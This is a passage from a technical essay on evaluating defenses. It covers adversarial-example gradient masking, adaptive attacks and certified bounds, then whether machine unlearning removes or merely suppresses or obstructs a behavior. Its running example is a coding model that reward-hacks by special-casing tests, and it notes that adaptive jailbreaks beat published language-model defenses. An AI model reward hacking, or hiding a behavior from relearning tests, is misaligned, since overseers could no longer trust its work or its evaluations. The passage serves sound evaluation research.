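- A larger limit does not lead to more successes. Every image permitted under the smaller limit is still permitted under the larger one.

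The rounded one-pixel classifier shows the fourth sign. It misclassifies a fifth of the permitted range, so ten random values will include at least one error about 89% of the time, while projected gradient descent never finds any.

In a real image, however, the errors may take up a tiny share of the permitted range. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. Random sampling can therefore show that errors exist, but finding none is very weak evidence that there are none.

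Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of five signs might not cover every case of masking. Designers of randomized defenses nevertheless began to treat it as a test that could rule masking out. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection. This defense adds random noise inside a network and sets the amount of noise through training. Its designers' tests found none of the five signs.

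Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes, using adversarial training in both cases. When a ten-step attack could change each color value by at most 4/255, the network without noise kept 50.9% accuracy and one of the noisy networks kept 60.6%. But when the attacker averaged 25 gradients at every step, so that the noise largely canceled out, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was higher than that of the network without noise (82.0% against 78.1%), so the noise had not damaged the network in general. Each of the sixteen noisy networks they tested looked more robust than its noise-free counterpart under the ordinary ten-step attack but was less robust once the attacker averaged the gradients.

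The signs probably didn't reveal this because they depend on comparisons between attacks. If noise weakens all the attacks by a similar amount, their results remain consistent. Carlini and colleagues had already noted that randomized models are the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks fail, which makes comparing black-box and white-box attacks less useful for such models. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged-gradient attack to the list, but expect even the longer list to miss some cases.

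A defense can also correct some errors and hide others. Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Defense Through Diverse Directions* that this has probably happened when white-box attacks mostly fail but black-box attacks do moderately well. They call it "nontrivial" to tell whether a defense has made a classifier more accurate under attack or has only made attacks harder.

### Adaptive attacks become the rule

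Because no fixed list of signs is enough, the tester has to design an attack for the particular defense. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works and restricted only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defense, they need to test it with a new adaptive attack. They also can't make a defense count as robust by limiting the attacker's computing time to, say, a thousand steps. If an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find on one classifier and one second on another, Athalye and colleagues consider the two equally robust.

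Carlini and colleagues turned this into general advice. Their group included people who had broken defenses as well as the designers of defensive distillation and adversarial training. They describe robustness as a "negative goal", since a defense only works if no attack gets past it. Even the best existing attacks are a poor test of this, because their designers tuned them on earlier defenses. The tester should instead work out why the new defense might stop those attacks, then build an attack that avoids the obstacle.

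They also recommend checking the attack itself, for example by doubling the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, the first run was too short, and its result is little evidence about the classifier. With a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but black-box attacks often need many more, sometimes over 100,000 queries to the classifier. This check only catches attacks that stopped too early. The attack on the rounded one-pixel classifier passes it because the attack is at 0.42 after both 100 and 200 steps.

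A better check for that problem is to run the attack on a similar network without the defense, or on one deliberately made fragile. If the attack fails there too, the attack is faulty. Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing a defense only with the attack used to train it, because the network may have learned to mask gradients from that attack specifically.

When a tester has several attacks, it matters how they combine the results. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as safe only if every attack fails on it:

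$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\;\mathbf{1}\big[c(a(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks, $a(x_i)$ is the image that attack $a$ produces from $x_i$, and the bracket is 1 if the classifier still gives the correct label and 0 otherwise. If two attacks each succeed on 30% of the images, with no overlap, reporting only the best attack would give 70% accuracy, while the correct figure is 40%.

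Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some useless defenses to satisfy every item, and they point out that the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses at the time, does not satisfy them all.

### Thirteen defenses with adaptive evaluations

Designers began to follow the advice to adapt attacks to the defense. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen defenses from recent leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and got past all of them, even though almost all of the papers had included an adaptive attack. The new attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the papers' own.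 A common mistake in the papers was to reuse an attack that had worked against an earlier defense without changing it for the new one.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Even a tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, which makes the loss jump. Between jumps the loss is almost flat, so a gradient describes only a tiny region around the image. The designers combined this with adversarial training and claimed 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradients at 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step of their attack. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16%, so the network was far less robust than adversarial training alone would have made it.

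Some attacks fail for reasons other than masking. Another of the defenses, asymmetrical adversarial training, adds a detector for each class to an ordinary classifier. When the classifier outputs "truck", the truck detector checks the image and may reject it. Tramèr and colleagues thought at first that this defense would hold, because its parts were simple and its designers had built a sensible adaptive attack. That attack first fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong labels. Only the detector for the predicted label matters, so this wasted much of the permitted change to the image. The improved attack chose one wrong label in advance, fooled the classifier into giving it, and then fooled the detector for that label. It repeated this for each wrong label and kept the best result. Accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%, with the detectors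 set to reject 5% of ordinary images.

In this case the gradients were probably fine, and the designers' attack failed because it optimized the wrong quantity. Even maximizing such a loss perfectly might not find an adversarial example when one exists. A defense that detects adversarial examples by their sensitivity to random noise had a related problem. Its designers had tested it on images from standard attacks, which tend to be either unusually close to the boundary between two labels or classified with unusually high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead made adversarial images whose logits resembled those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector had reportedly caught 71.4% of adversarial examples, but it caught none from the final version of their attack.

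The researchers who attacked asymmetrical adversarial training could not reduce its accuracy to zero. They stopped because the defense was simple and showed no sign of masking, their attack was also simple, and doubling its steps and starting it from ten random points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They thought a much better attack was unlikely, but acknowledged that without a proof their estimate remains empirical, as it must in any such evaluation.

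### Standardized attack suites

Designing a new attack for each defense takes skill and time, and designers may not try hard to break their own work. One alternative is a fixed set of strong attacks that anyone can run. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step sizes automatically. The third looks for the smallest change to the input that produces an error, and the fourth searches at random without gradients.

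One of the gradient attacks uses a new loss, which deals with the problem that defensive distillation had caused:

$$\ell_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\max_{j \neq y} Z_j \;-\; Z_y}{Z_{\text{first}} - Z_{\text{third}}}$$

Here $Z_y$ is the logit of the correct class, and $Z_{\text{first}}$ and $Z_{\text{third}}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Making all the logits 100 times larger multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so this loss stays the same, whereas the usual loss changes. For example, one CIFAR-10 network labeled 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. An attack with the usual loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, but an attack with the new loss and a few restarts reduced it to 44.5%.

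Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, all without random components. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. The accuracy of Madry and colleagues' network fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%, and some defenses reported as better than it turned out to be considerably worse.

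Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, since a defense that passes it may still be fragile. They tested four defenses that Tramèr and colleagues also tested. Hand-designed attacks completely broke two of these, but AutoAttack succeeded only partly against them. For example, it left k-Winners-Take-All with 18.5% accuracy. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to defenses that detect and reject adversarial examples. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, accounts for these limits by listing each model's best known accuracy under any attack next to its accuracy under AutoAttack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

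Any fixed suite of attacks has this weakness. Tramèr and colleagues state as an informal theorem that for every attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it. They therefore treat earlier attacks, including adaptive ones aimed at other defenses, only as a sanity check. The developer of the coding model has so far done the equivalent of this check, because the 2,000 steps come from a single relearning procedure chosen beforehand.

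The same thing has happened with defenses meant to stop people from tricking language models into breaking their rules. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested twelve published defenses with adaptive attacks, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### Why certified defenses are different

One successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but no number of failed ones proves it, because an attack that ends at $x_{\text{att}}$ only limits from one side how robust the classifier can be. A certified defense supplies a limit on the other side. Let the margin $m(x')$ be the correct class's logit minus the highest of the other logits, so that the classifier is right as long as the margin is positive. The defense comes with a number $B(x)$ that the margin provably never falls below:

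$$B(x) \;\le\; \min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} m(x') \;\le\; m(x_{\text{att}})$$

If $B(x)$ is positive, no permitted image can fool the classifier, including images that no known attack would find. Better attacks lower the right side, but never below $B(x)$.

One way to get such a bound is from the classifier's steepest possible slope. The undefended one-pixel classifier has a logit of −0.3 at 0.42 and a slope of 10 everywhere. A change of less than 0.03 can't raise the logit above zero, so the label must remain "cat" within that limit. The rippled version has the same logit at 0.42, but its slope can reach 40, so the same argument only covers changes of less than 0.0075. The ripple that misdirected the one-step attack therefore makes the proof harder. Masking gives a defense no advantage here because the bound has to hold for every permitted image, not just those a search happens to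 reach.

Certification is difficult because, as Bender and colleagues note, the steepest slope of an arbitrary network can be extremely hard to estimate, and a loose estimate certifies almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues add that most certification methods work only on networks designed for them. A certificate also applies only to the images that someone has checked, not to new ones.

Where robustness can be proved, there is little doubt about a classifier's accuracy under attack. Among the handwritten-digit classifiers that Croce and Hein tested, the most robust one came with a proof that it keeps at least 93.32% accuracy when each pixel changes by up to 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so a stronger attack within the same limit could lower it by at most another 0.64 points.

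*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) still found that, for harder images, certified guarantees were weaker than the apparent robustness of adversarial training. Adaptive attacks have also been designed against certified defenses, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) gives the "Shadow Attack" as an example. If the proof is correct, such an attack can succeed only outside what the certificate covers, for example by making a larger change than the stated limit, but that may still matter to someone who uses the classifier.

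### Image robustness in 2026

Adversarial training has improved steadily since 2018. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, published between 2018 and 2024, for attacks that change each color value by at most 8/255. It describes AutoAttack as a widely accepted test. *Auto-ART* (2026) evaluates ten of these models. The best, from 2023, keeps 70.69% accuracy, while the network of Madry and colleagues kept 44.04% under AutoAttack with the same limit. This is substantial progress on a test where it is hard to score well without being robust, but the better model still misclassifies almost three in ten images when they are altered in ways a person would barely notice.

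*Auto-ART* also screens models for masking automatically. One of its checks, like the second of the five warning signs, compares white-box with black-box results. The experiment with Parametric Noise Injection suggests that this check can help find suspicious defenses but cannot show that a defense is free of masking.

Adversarial training still lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The network of Madry and colleagues labels 87% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95% for the ordinarily trained network that Athalye and colleagues used. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that this trade-off persists, that the method scales poorly to larger models, and that robustness to one kind of change does not carry over to others. It also reports that randomized smoothing, a certification method that classifies many noisy copies of an image, requires a lot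 of computation, and that its guarantees usually cover only the smallest of the changes a person would fail to notice. According to the paper, no existing defense is satisfactory in scalability, guarantees and practical robustness at once.

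## Suppression, obstruction and removal told apart

The developer of the coding model knows that special-casing returned after 2,000 steps of one relearning procedure. Another procedure might restore it sooner. Let $C_A(\theta)$ be the relearning cost of a model with weights $\theta$ under procedure $A$, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of procedures that the threat model allows. The lowest cost over that set is

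$$C^*(\theta) = \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} C_A(\theta) \;\le\; C_A(\theta)$$

Tokens are usually a fairer unit than steps for comparing different fine-tuning procedures, because a step with a larger batch uses more data. The threat model also has to include what the tester starts with. Someone who kept a copy of the uncorrected weights could restore special-casing by loading them, without any training, and we would learn nothing about the corrected model.

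Every relearning test gives an upper bound on $C^*$. The developer's test shows that $C^*$ is at most 2,000 steps. If a second procedure needs 300 steps, the bound falls to 300, and if it needs 10,000, the bound stays at 2,000. A claim of removal needs a lower bound, a number of steps below which no permitted procedure can restore the behavior. Certified defenses provide such a bound for images, but a tester cannot get one by collecting failed relearning runs. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Deep Ignorance* that a different attack on the language models they tested might bring out worse behavior than their own attacks did.

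Even a known value of $C^*$ would need something to compare it with. A capable model can learn almost any behavior with enough training, including one it never had, so $C^*$ is finite even after perfect removal. The natural standard is the never-trained reference $\theta_{\text{ref}}$. If the behavior is gone, restoring it should cost about as much as teaching it to that model for the first time:

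$$C^*(\theta) \approx C^*(\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

The three possible states of a corrected model then differ as follows.

| State | What produces the behavior | Ordinary relearning | Lowest cost $C^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Still in the weights | Much faster than the reference | Below the reference |
| Obstruction | Still in the weights | Slow, because the model has become harder to train | Below the reference, if a permitted procedure gets around the obstacle |
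| Removal | Gone | About as fast as the reference | About equal to the reference |

The tester can measure only upper bounds for the reference model too, so must search as hard for a fast fine-tuning procedure on it as on the corrected model. Otherwise the reference may look slower than it is, and a model with nothing left of the behavior would seem to still contain it in hidden form.

Matching the reference is necessary for removal, but it does not prove it. One can split the cost into three parts:

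$$C_A(\theta) = C_A(\theta_{\text{ref}}) - s + o$$

Here $s$ is the training saved by whatever remains of the behavior, and $o$ is the extra training needed because the model differs from the reference in some way that slows relearning. Suppose the reference, a never-trained model, would learn special-casing in 400 steps. After the earlier correction method, special-casing came back in 50 steps, which fits $s = 350$ and $o = 0$. But a model with $s = 350$ and $o = 350$ would take 400 steps, the same as the reference, even though it had kept just as much of the behavior as the model that took 50.

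### Rival definitions of unlearning

Researchers who work on unlearning do not agree that the never-trained reference is the right standard. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, defend it in a strict form. They want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified part of the training data. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the part to forget and $R$ the rest. Training involves random choices, so retraining on $R$ produces a distribution of possible models, $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$. Exact unlearning produces the same distribution, and approximate unlearning comes within a tolerance $\tau$ of it:

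$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model. The distance may compare weights or behavior. The definition that Ren and colleagues give, which compares output distributions, is one version of this.

Yoon and colleagues list other aims that researchers also call unlearning, including making certain outputs less likely, scrambling the model's internal response to a topic, overwriting facts, and teaching the model to refuse. They consider these aims useful but want them to have their own names and tests. They object that many benchmarks give a model a better score for failing to give the correct answer. A model that refuses every question gets the best possible score, even though a model that never saw the data would sometimes give a partly correct answer. They also describe a model trained on unauthorized solutions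 to mathematics problems. If it no longer answers those problems but still solves other hard ones because of what it learned from the solutions, the data still influences it.

The strict definition is hard to apply to reward hacking because the developer has to decide what $F$ is. The never-trained reference for the coding model could be a model that never saw the tasks with weak tests, or one that saw the same tasks with tests too thorough to special-case. These models would probably differ in general coding ability, and might differ in how fast they learn to special-case tests. Yoon and colleagues make a similar point about requests to forget "harmful behavior", for which someone must first choose which knowledge counts as harmful.

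Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, define successful unlearning in terms of capabilities. The developer supplies examples of what the model should and should not be able to do, and neither set has to be part of the training data. A method succeeds if the model keeps the wanted capabilities and still lacks the unwanted ones after someone tries to bring them out by fine-tuning. A model trained on perfectly filtered data is a gold standard for comparison, but the definition does not require matching it in every respect.

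A weaker standard looks only at outputs. *UNO*, the paper on image generators, defines behavioral suppression by a limit on how often the model produces something close to the forgotten data $\mathcal{D}_f$:

$$P\big(\mathrm{sim}(x, \mathcal{D}_f) \ge \delta\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is a generated image and sim measures similarity. The thresholds $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ set the degree of forgetting, much as $\tau$ does in the stricter definition. A model can meet this condition with all the forgotten material still in its weights, and the paper acknowledges this.

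Suppression may be enough for a developer who keeps the weights private and only needs the behavior not to appear in use. A developer who releases the weights may care mostly about how much effort an attacker needs to bring the behavior back. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) take this view of dangerous knowledge in *DETER*, accepting that an attacker can still teach it to the model and aiming to make that harder without harming useful capabilities. Obstruction would meet this goal as long as no low-effort procedure got around it. But achieving either goal would not justify concluding, as the developer of the coding model did, that a behavior is gone.

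### When relearning is faster than the reference

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, tested image classifiers that had supposedly forgotten one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. As references, they also trained ten networks from scratch without that class, each with a different random seed. Using several references lets a tester measure how much retrained networks differ from one another.

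They then fine-tuned each network on five images from the forgotten class and counted the epochs (passes through the training images) until it recognised at least 90% of new images from that class. The table shows the retrained networks and four unlearning methods. Before relearning, networks from all four methods recognised almost no images from the forgotten class and at least 96.9% of images from other classes.

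| Network | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | – |

SSD and POUR-D fit the definition of suppression. Networks treated with these methods appeared to have forgotten the class, but in the runs where they relearned it, they did so sooner than any retrained network and kept much more of their other abilities.

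SCRUB was faster still, but by then its networks got every image from the other classes wrong. They had presumably begun to give almost everything the forgotten label, which takes no memory of the class. A relearning cost is therefore only informative if the model still works when the behavior returns. With $r(\theta)$ for its performance on other tasks and $r^*$ for a minimum that the tester sets, the cost becomes

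$$C_A = \min\{\,t : h(\theta_t) \ge h^* \ \text{and}\ r(\theta_t) \ge r^*\,\}$$

If the minimum were 75%, for example, SSD's times would not change, but the retrained networks would not have met it at 44 to 48 epochs. The gap between them might be wider than the table shows.

Amnesiac's networks never recovered within the training that Yong and colleagues allowed. This could be chance, since three of the ten retrained networks also failed. At that 30% failure rate, three runs in a row would fail about 3% of the time.

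Yong and colleagues also compared the networks' internal representations of the forgotten class, using a similarity score that reaches 1 when two networks represent the same images as similar to one another. Networks retrained without the class scored about 0.80 against one another. SSD's network scored 0.60 against them, barely above the 0.58 of the original network, which had been trained on the class. Amnesiac resisted relearning best, but its network scored only 0.09, which makes it very unlike a network trained without the class.

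A difference in representations can also come from damage, so it does not show that the class is still there. Yong and colleagues take a score outside the range of the retrained networks to show that the unlearned network differs from them, but they do not take a score inside that range as proof of forgetting. They also prove that two networks can give identical outputs on all the data while their representations differ, so tests of outputs can miss such differences.

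### When relearning is as slow as the reference

Lee and colleagues tested whether a model that behaves like the reference also relearns like it. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Their reference had the same architecture but was trained only on the English text. To try to remove the bilingual model's Korean, they trained it to reproduce the reference's output probabilities on both languages until almost no difference remained. Judged by any test of outputs, this is close to perfect unlearning. They also trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the reference in the same way.

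Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates, and judged each model at the rate that worked best for the attacker. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean quickly. The reference and the fresh network learned it much more slowly, at similar speeds. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the models were supposed to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

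The two imitators had the same teacher and gave almost the same outputs, but they started from different weights. The fast relearning must therefore have come from something in the old weights that no longer affected the outputs. This clearly demonstrates suppression, because a nonzero $s$ is the only plausible explanation.

Outside such experiments, developers seldom have a reference to imitate. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the second step with a more realistic teacher, a model already treated with an ordinary unlearning method. A fresh network trained to imitate this teacher relearned much more slowly than the teacher did, and in some cases about as slowly as the reference. The results were weakest for arithmetic with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method that pushes the model's internal activations on unwanted material toward a random direction. After RMU,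 the teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% after the best of the other methods, and the fresh network may have learned some of this remaining ability from it.

The case for removal is stronger here than relearning times alone would make it. The fresh network started with no Korean in its weights, so it can only have learned whatever Korean the teacher's outputs revealed. This is not proof, but it is a reason to expect slow relearning under untried procedures too, which a claim of removal requires. The coding model's developer cannot make this argument, because the corrective training started from the weights that had learned the trick.

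Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one partway:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is a set of random weights, $\beta$ sets their scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0, which keeps the unlearned model, to 1, which discards it. The damaged model was then trained to imitate the undamaged one. Larger values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower but required more computation. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computation. This suggests that partly erased models lie on a scale between suppression and removal.

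Filtering the training data avoids the problem of old weights, since the model never learns the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed the 8.4% of documents in the main training phase that contained at least two terms from a list. They then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over about 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models withstood this better than models that had received safeguards after training, by more than a factor of ten.

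A second experiment fine-tuned the models on only ordinary Wikipedia text. Models protected by circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material, soon regained their knowledge of biological threats. The filtered models' scores did not change. By Deeb and Roger's argument, most of what the circuit-broken models regained must still have been in their weights, because general Wikipedia text could have taught them very little about the topic.

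Filtered models approximate models that were never trained on the knowledge, so these experiments measure how hard it is to learn for the first time. O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large obstacle, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data may be harder to get. The dataset and tests they used reportedly cost over $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also answer questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. None of the defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages, so the models' lack of the knowledge gave little protection against attackers who can use both.

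A never-trained model probably needs much less fine-tuning to learn reward hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They attacked models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Special-casing is closer to a propensity, because any model that can write code can already return a stored answer and only has to become more likely to do it. If a never-trained model learns to special-case within a few hundred steps, the absence of the behavior cannot explain why the corrected model needs 2,000.

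### When relearning is slower than the reference

Some corrected models relearn more slowly than the reference, as the digit generators in *UNO* did. The paper measures the increase in forgotten content after 50 steps on 20 forgotten images and divides it by the increase in the retrained generator, so the ratio should be near 1 if the content was removed. The ratios were between 1.33 and 1.53 for faces, which suggests suppression, and between 0 and 0.32 for digits. The ratio of 0 came from gradient ascent, which had damaged the generator so badly that its images were unrecognizable. But the paper's own method scored 0.27 and left image quality nearly unchanged, so general damage is not an obvious explanation for its low ratio.

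Slower relearning does not always mean more complete removal. Complete removal only means that $s = 0$, so a relearning cost above the reference requires a positive $o$. The paper takes the digit result as a sign that the model had successfully unlearned the data, but slow relearning alone does not justify that inference.

Glarou and Jaggi report a much larger effect in language models. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They ranked the documents in a large collection of educational web pages by medical content, using a classifier, and removed the top fifth, measured in tokens. They trained models on the rest, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. This pushed the models away from predicting medical text throughout training and added about 2% to the computation.

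To measure how much training relearning takes, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted new PubMed text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. They chose the fastest learning rate for each model. The table shows how many millions of tokens the fine-tuning took. Token filtering also removes medical passages from documents that are mostly about something else, and they applied RMU to the filtered model after training.

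| Parameters | Filtering alone | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, relearning took about 20 times as many tokens after suppression during training as after filtering alone, and suppression hardly changed the model's loss on general text. In the smallest model, relearning took only 3 times as many. The absolute amounts are small, however. Even 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training.

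The suppressed model also behaved differently from the filtered one before any relearning. On PubMed text, the filtered model's loss was 0.21 above the unfiltered model's, and the suppressed model's was 8.04 above it. The larger gap means that the suppressed model typically gave the correct next token a probability around 3,000 times lower than the unfiltered model did. A model that had never been trained on medical text would not assign such low probabilities. By Ren and colleagues' definition, the extra suppression moved the model further from the goal of unlearning.

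The suppressed model probably did not take longer to relearn simply because its loss had further to fall. RMU left the largest model with a loss 4.05 above the unfiltered model's, but that model needed only 0.15 million tokens to recover. In another experiment with the smallest model, Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary training and suppression share the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. This raised the initial medical loss from 0.47 to 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, but left the amount of training needed to relearn almost unchanged, at about 1.6 times that needed after filtering alone. Relearning time seems to depend on how the suppression changed the weights, which the initial loss does not show.

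This is the hard case for anyone who measures removal by how much training it takes to relearn the behavior. If filtering alone produces a true never-trained reference, then the absence of medical knowledge accounts for at most 0.10 million of the 2.09 million tokens. Something else must account for the other 1.99 million, so we can't tell from the total whether any knowledge remains. The coding model has the same problem. The reference needs 400 steps and the coding model needs 2,000, which tells us only that $o - s = 1{,}600$. The trick might be gone, with $s = 0$ and $o = 1{,}600$, or it might be as well preserved as after the earlier correction method, with $s = 350$ and $o = 1{,}950$. The second possibility is plausible because a network can compute exactly the same function as another and still be much harder to train.

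A defender of removal can reply that the filtered model was a poor reference because it still knew some medicine. The filter caught 99% of the documents that counted as medical, but that category left out psychiatry, epidemiology, public health, pregnancy and molecular biology, much of which helps in predicting medical papers. The filtered model's small initial gap of 0.21 supports this reply, as does the fact that it closed the gap in 0.10 million tokens, or two to three fine-tuning steps of about 41,000 tokens each. That is too little training to learn medicine, so the model was probably just adjusting to the style of PubMed papers. A model with no medical knowledge would presumably have needed more training, so part of the twentyfold difference may come from knowledge that suppression removed and filtering left behind.

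Suppression may also have removed supporting features, internal patterns that the model learned from other subjects but could reuse for medicine. Relearning would then be slow because the model had to rebuild them. This would be a real loss, not a case of medical knowledge hidden behind an obstacle. But a model never trained on medicine would still have these features, so the amount of training needed to relearn medicine would reflect more than the absence of medical knowledge.

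The reply probably explains some of the difference, but there are reasons to doubt that it explains all of it. Token filtering removes medical passages that ordinary filtering misses, so it should give a better reference. It raised the number of tokens needed to retrain the largest model to only 0.23 million, about a ninth of the number needed after suppression. Token filtering and RMU also both harmed that model's performance on biology questions more than suppression did, yet left it much faster to retrain. If the loss of features shared with neighboring subjects had slowed retraining, suppression should have harmed biology the most. Suppression could still have removed features that matter for medicine but not for those questions.

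Two further results are harder to interpret. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning to 16 million tokens, the suppressed model did about as well as the token-filtered one on medical questions. This could mean that both had started with about the same knowledge and that training gradually wore down an obstacle in one of them, but two models with different knowledge could also converge after enough training. In the smallest model, suppression increased the training needed to relearn medicine even without filtering, when ordinary training was still teaching the model medicine. This is closer to the case of the coding model, which also learned the unwanted behavior. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a larger model trained this way might have enough capacity for both objectives and keep its medical knowledge despite the suppression.

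They leave open whether their models differ in how much medical knowledge remains or in how the models organize it. Their 2.09 million tokens is only an upper bound on $C^*$. They tuned the learning rate and its warmup but did not design a procedure to get around this kind of suppression, and several earlier defenses against fine-tuning failed once attackers trained for longer or in a different way. If a new procedure restored the suppressed model's medical ability with fewer tokens than a well-filtered model needs under any procedure, that would be strong evidence that the suppressed model had retained the knowledge.

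## Models that compute the same function but are harder to train

Two models can give the same output for every input and still respond very differently to training, because gradient descent changes the weights, and many sets of weights can compute the same function. A developer can therefore make a behavior slow to relearn without removing any of it.

### A change of coordinates

Take a model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the loss

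$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(b-1)^2$$

Both weights start at zero, and the loss is lowest when both equal 1. Suppose $b$ controls an unwanted behavior, which is fully restored when $b = 1$. At the start, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is −1, so gradient descent with a step size of 1 moves both weights to 1 in one step.

The developer now releases the model with $b$ written as $c/100$. The released weights are $a$ and $c$, and the model divides $c$ by 100 whenever it needs $b$. Since $c$ starts at zero, so does $b$, and every output is the same as before. By the chain rule, however, the slope is now

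$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial c} = \frac{1}{100}\left(\frac{c}{100} - 1\right)$$

which is −0.01 at the start. One step raises $c$ to 0.01 and therefore $b$ to only 0.0001. Every later step also removes one ten-thousandth of the remaining error:

$$1 - b_t = \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^t$$

The error in $b$ takes about 6,900 steps to halve, while training still learns $a$ in one step.

Anyone who notices the factor of 100 can divide $c$ by it once, store the result as $b$, and train $b$ directly. Learning then takes one step again. The developer's change cannot have removed anything, because a single division undoes it. In the earlier split of relearning steps, $s$ is unchanged and $o$ has grown from zero to thousands. So a change can obstruct relearning without removing anything, although we can't infer from this example how often that happens. Attackers of image classifiers used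 reparameterization for the opposite purpose, to make a search easier.

### Curvature and the condition number

The delay comes from a difference in curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as a weight moves. The curvature is 1 for $a$ and 1/10,000 for $c$. If a weight has curvature $\lambda$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies its error by $1 - \eta\lambda$, so the error shrinks only if $\eta$ is below $2/\lambda$. A step size of 10,000 would eliminate the error in $c$ in one step, but it would multiply the error in $a$ by −9,999 at every step. The step size must therefore stay below 2 for the error in $a$ to shrink, and even close to that limit the error in $b$ takes about 3,500 steps to halve.

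The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest:

$$\mathrm{cond} = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

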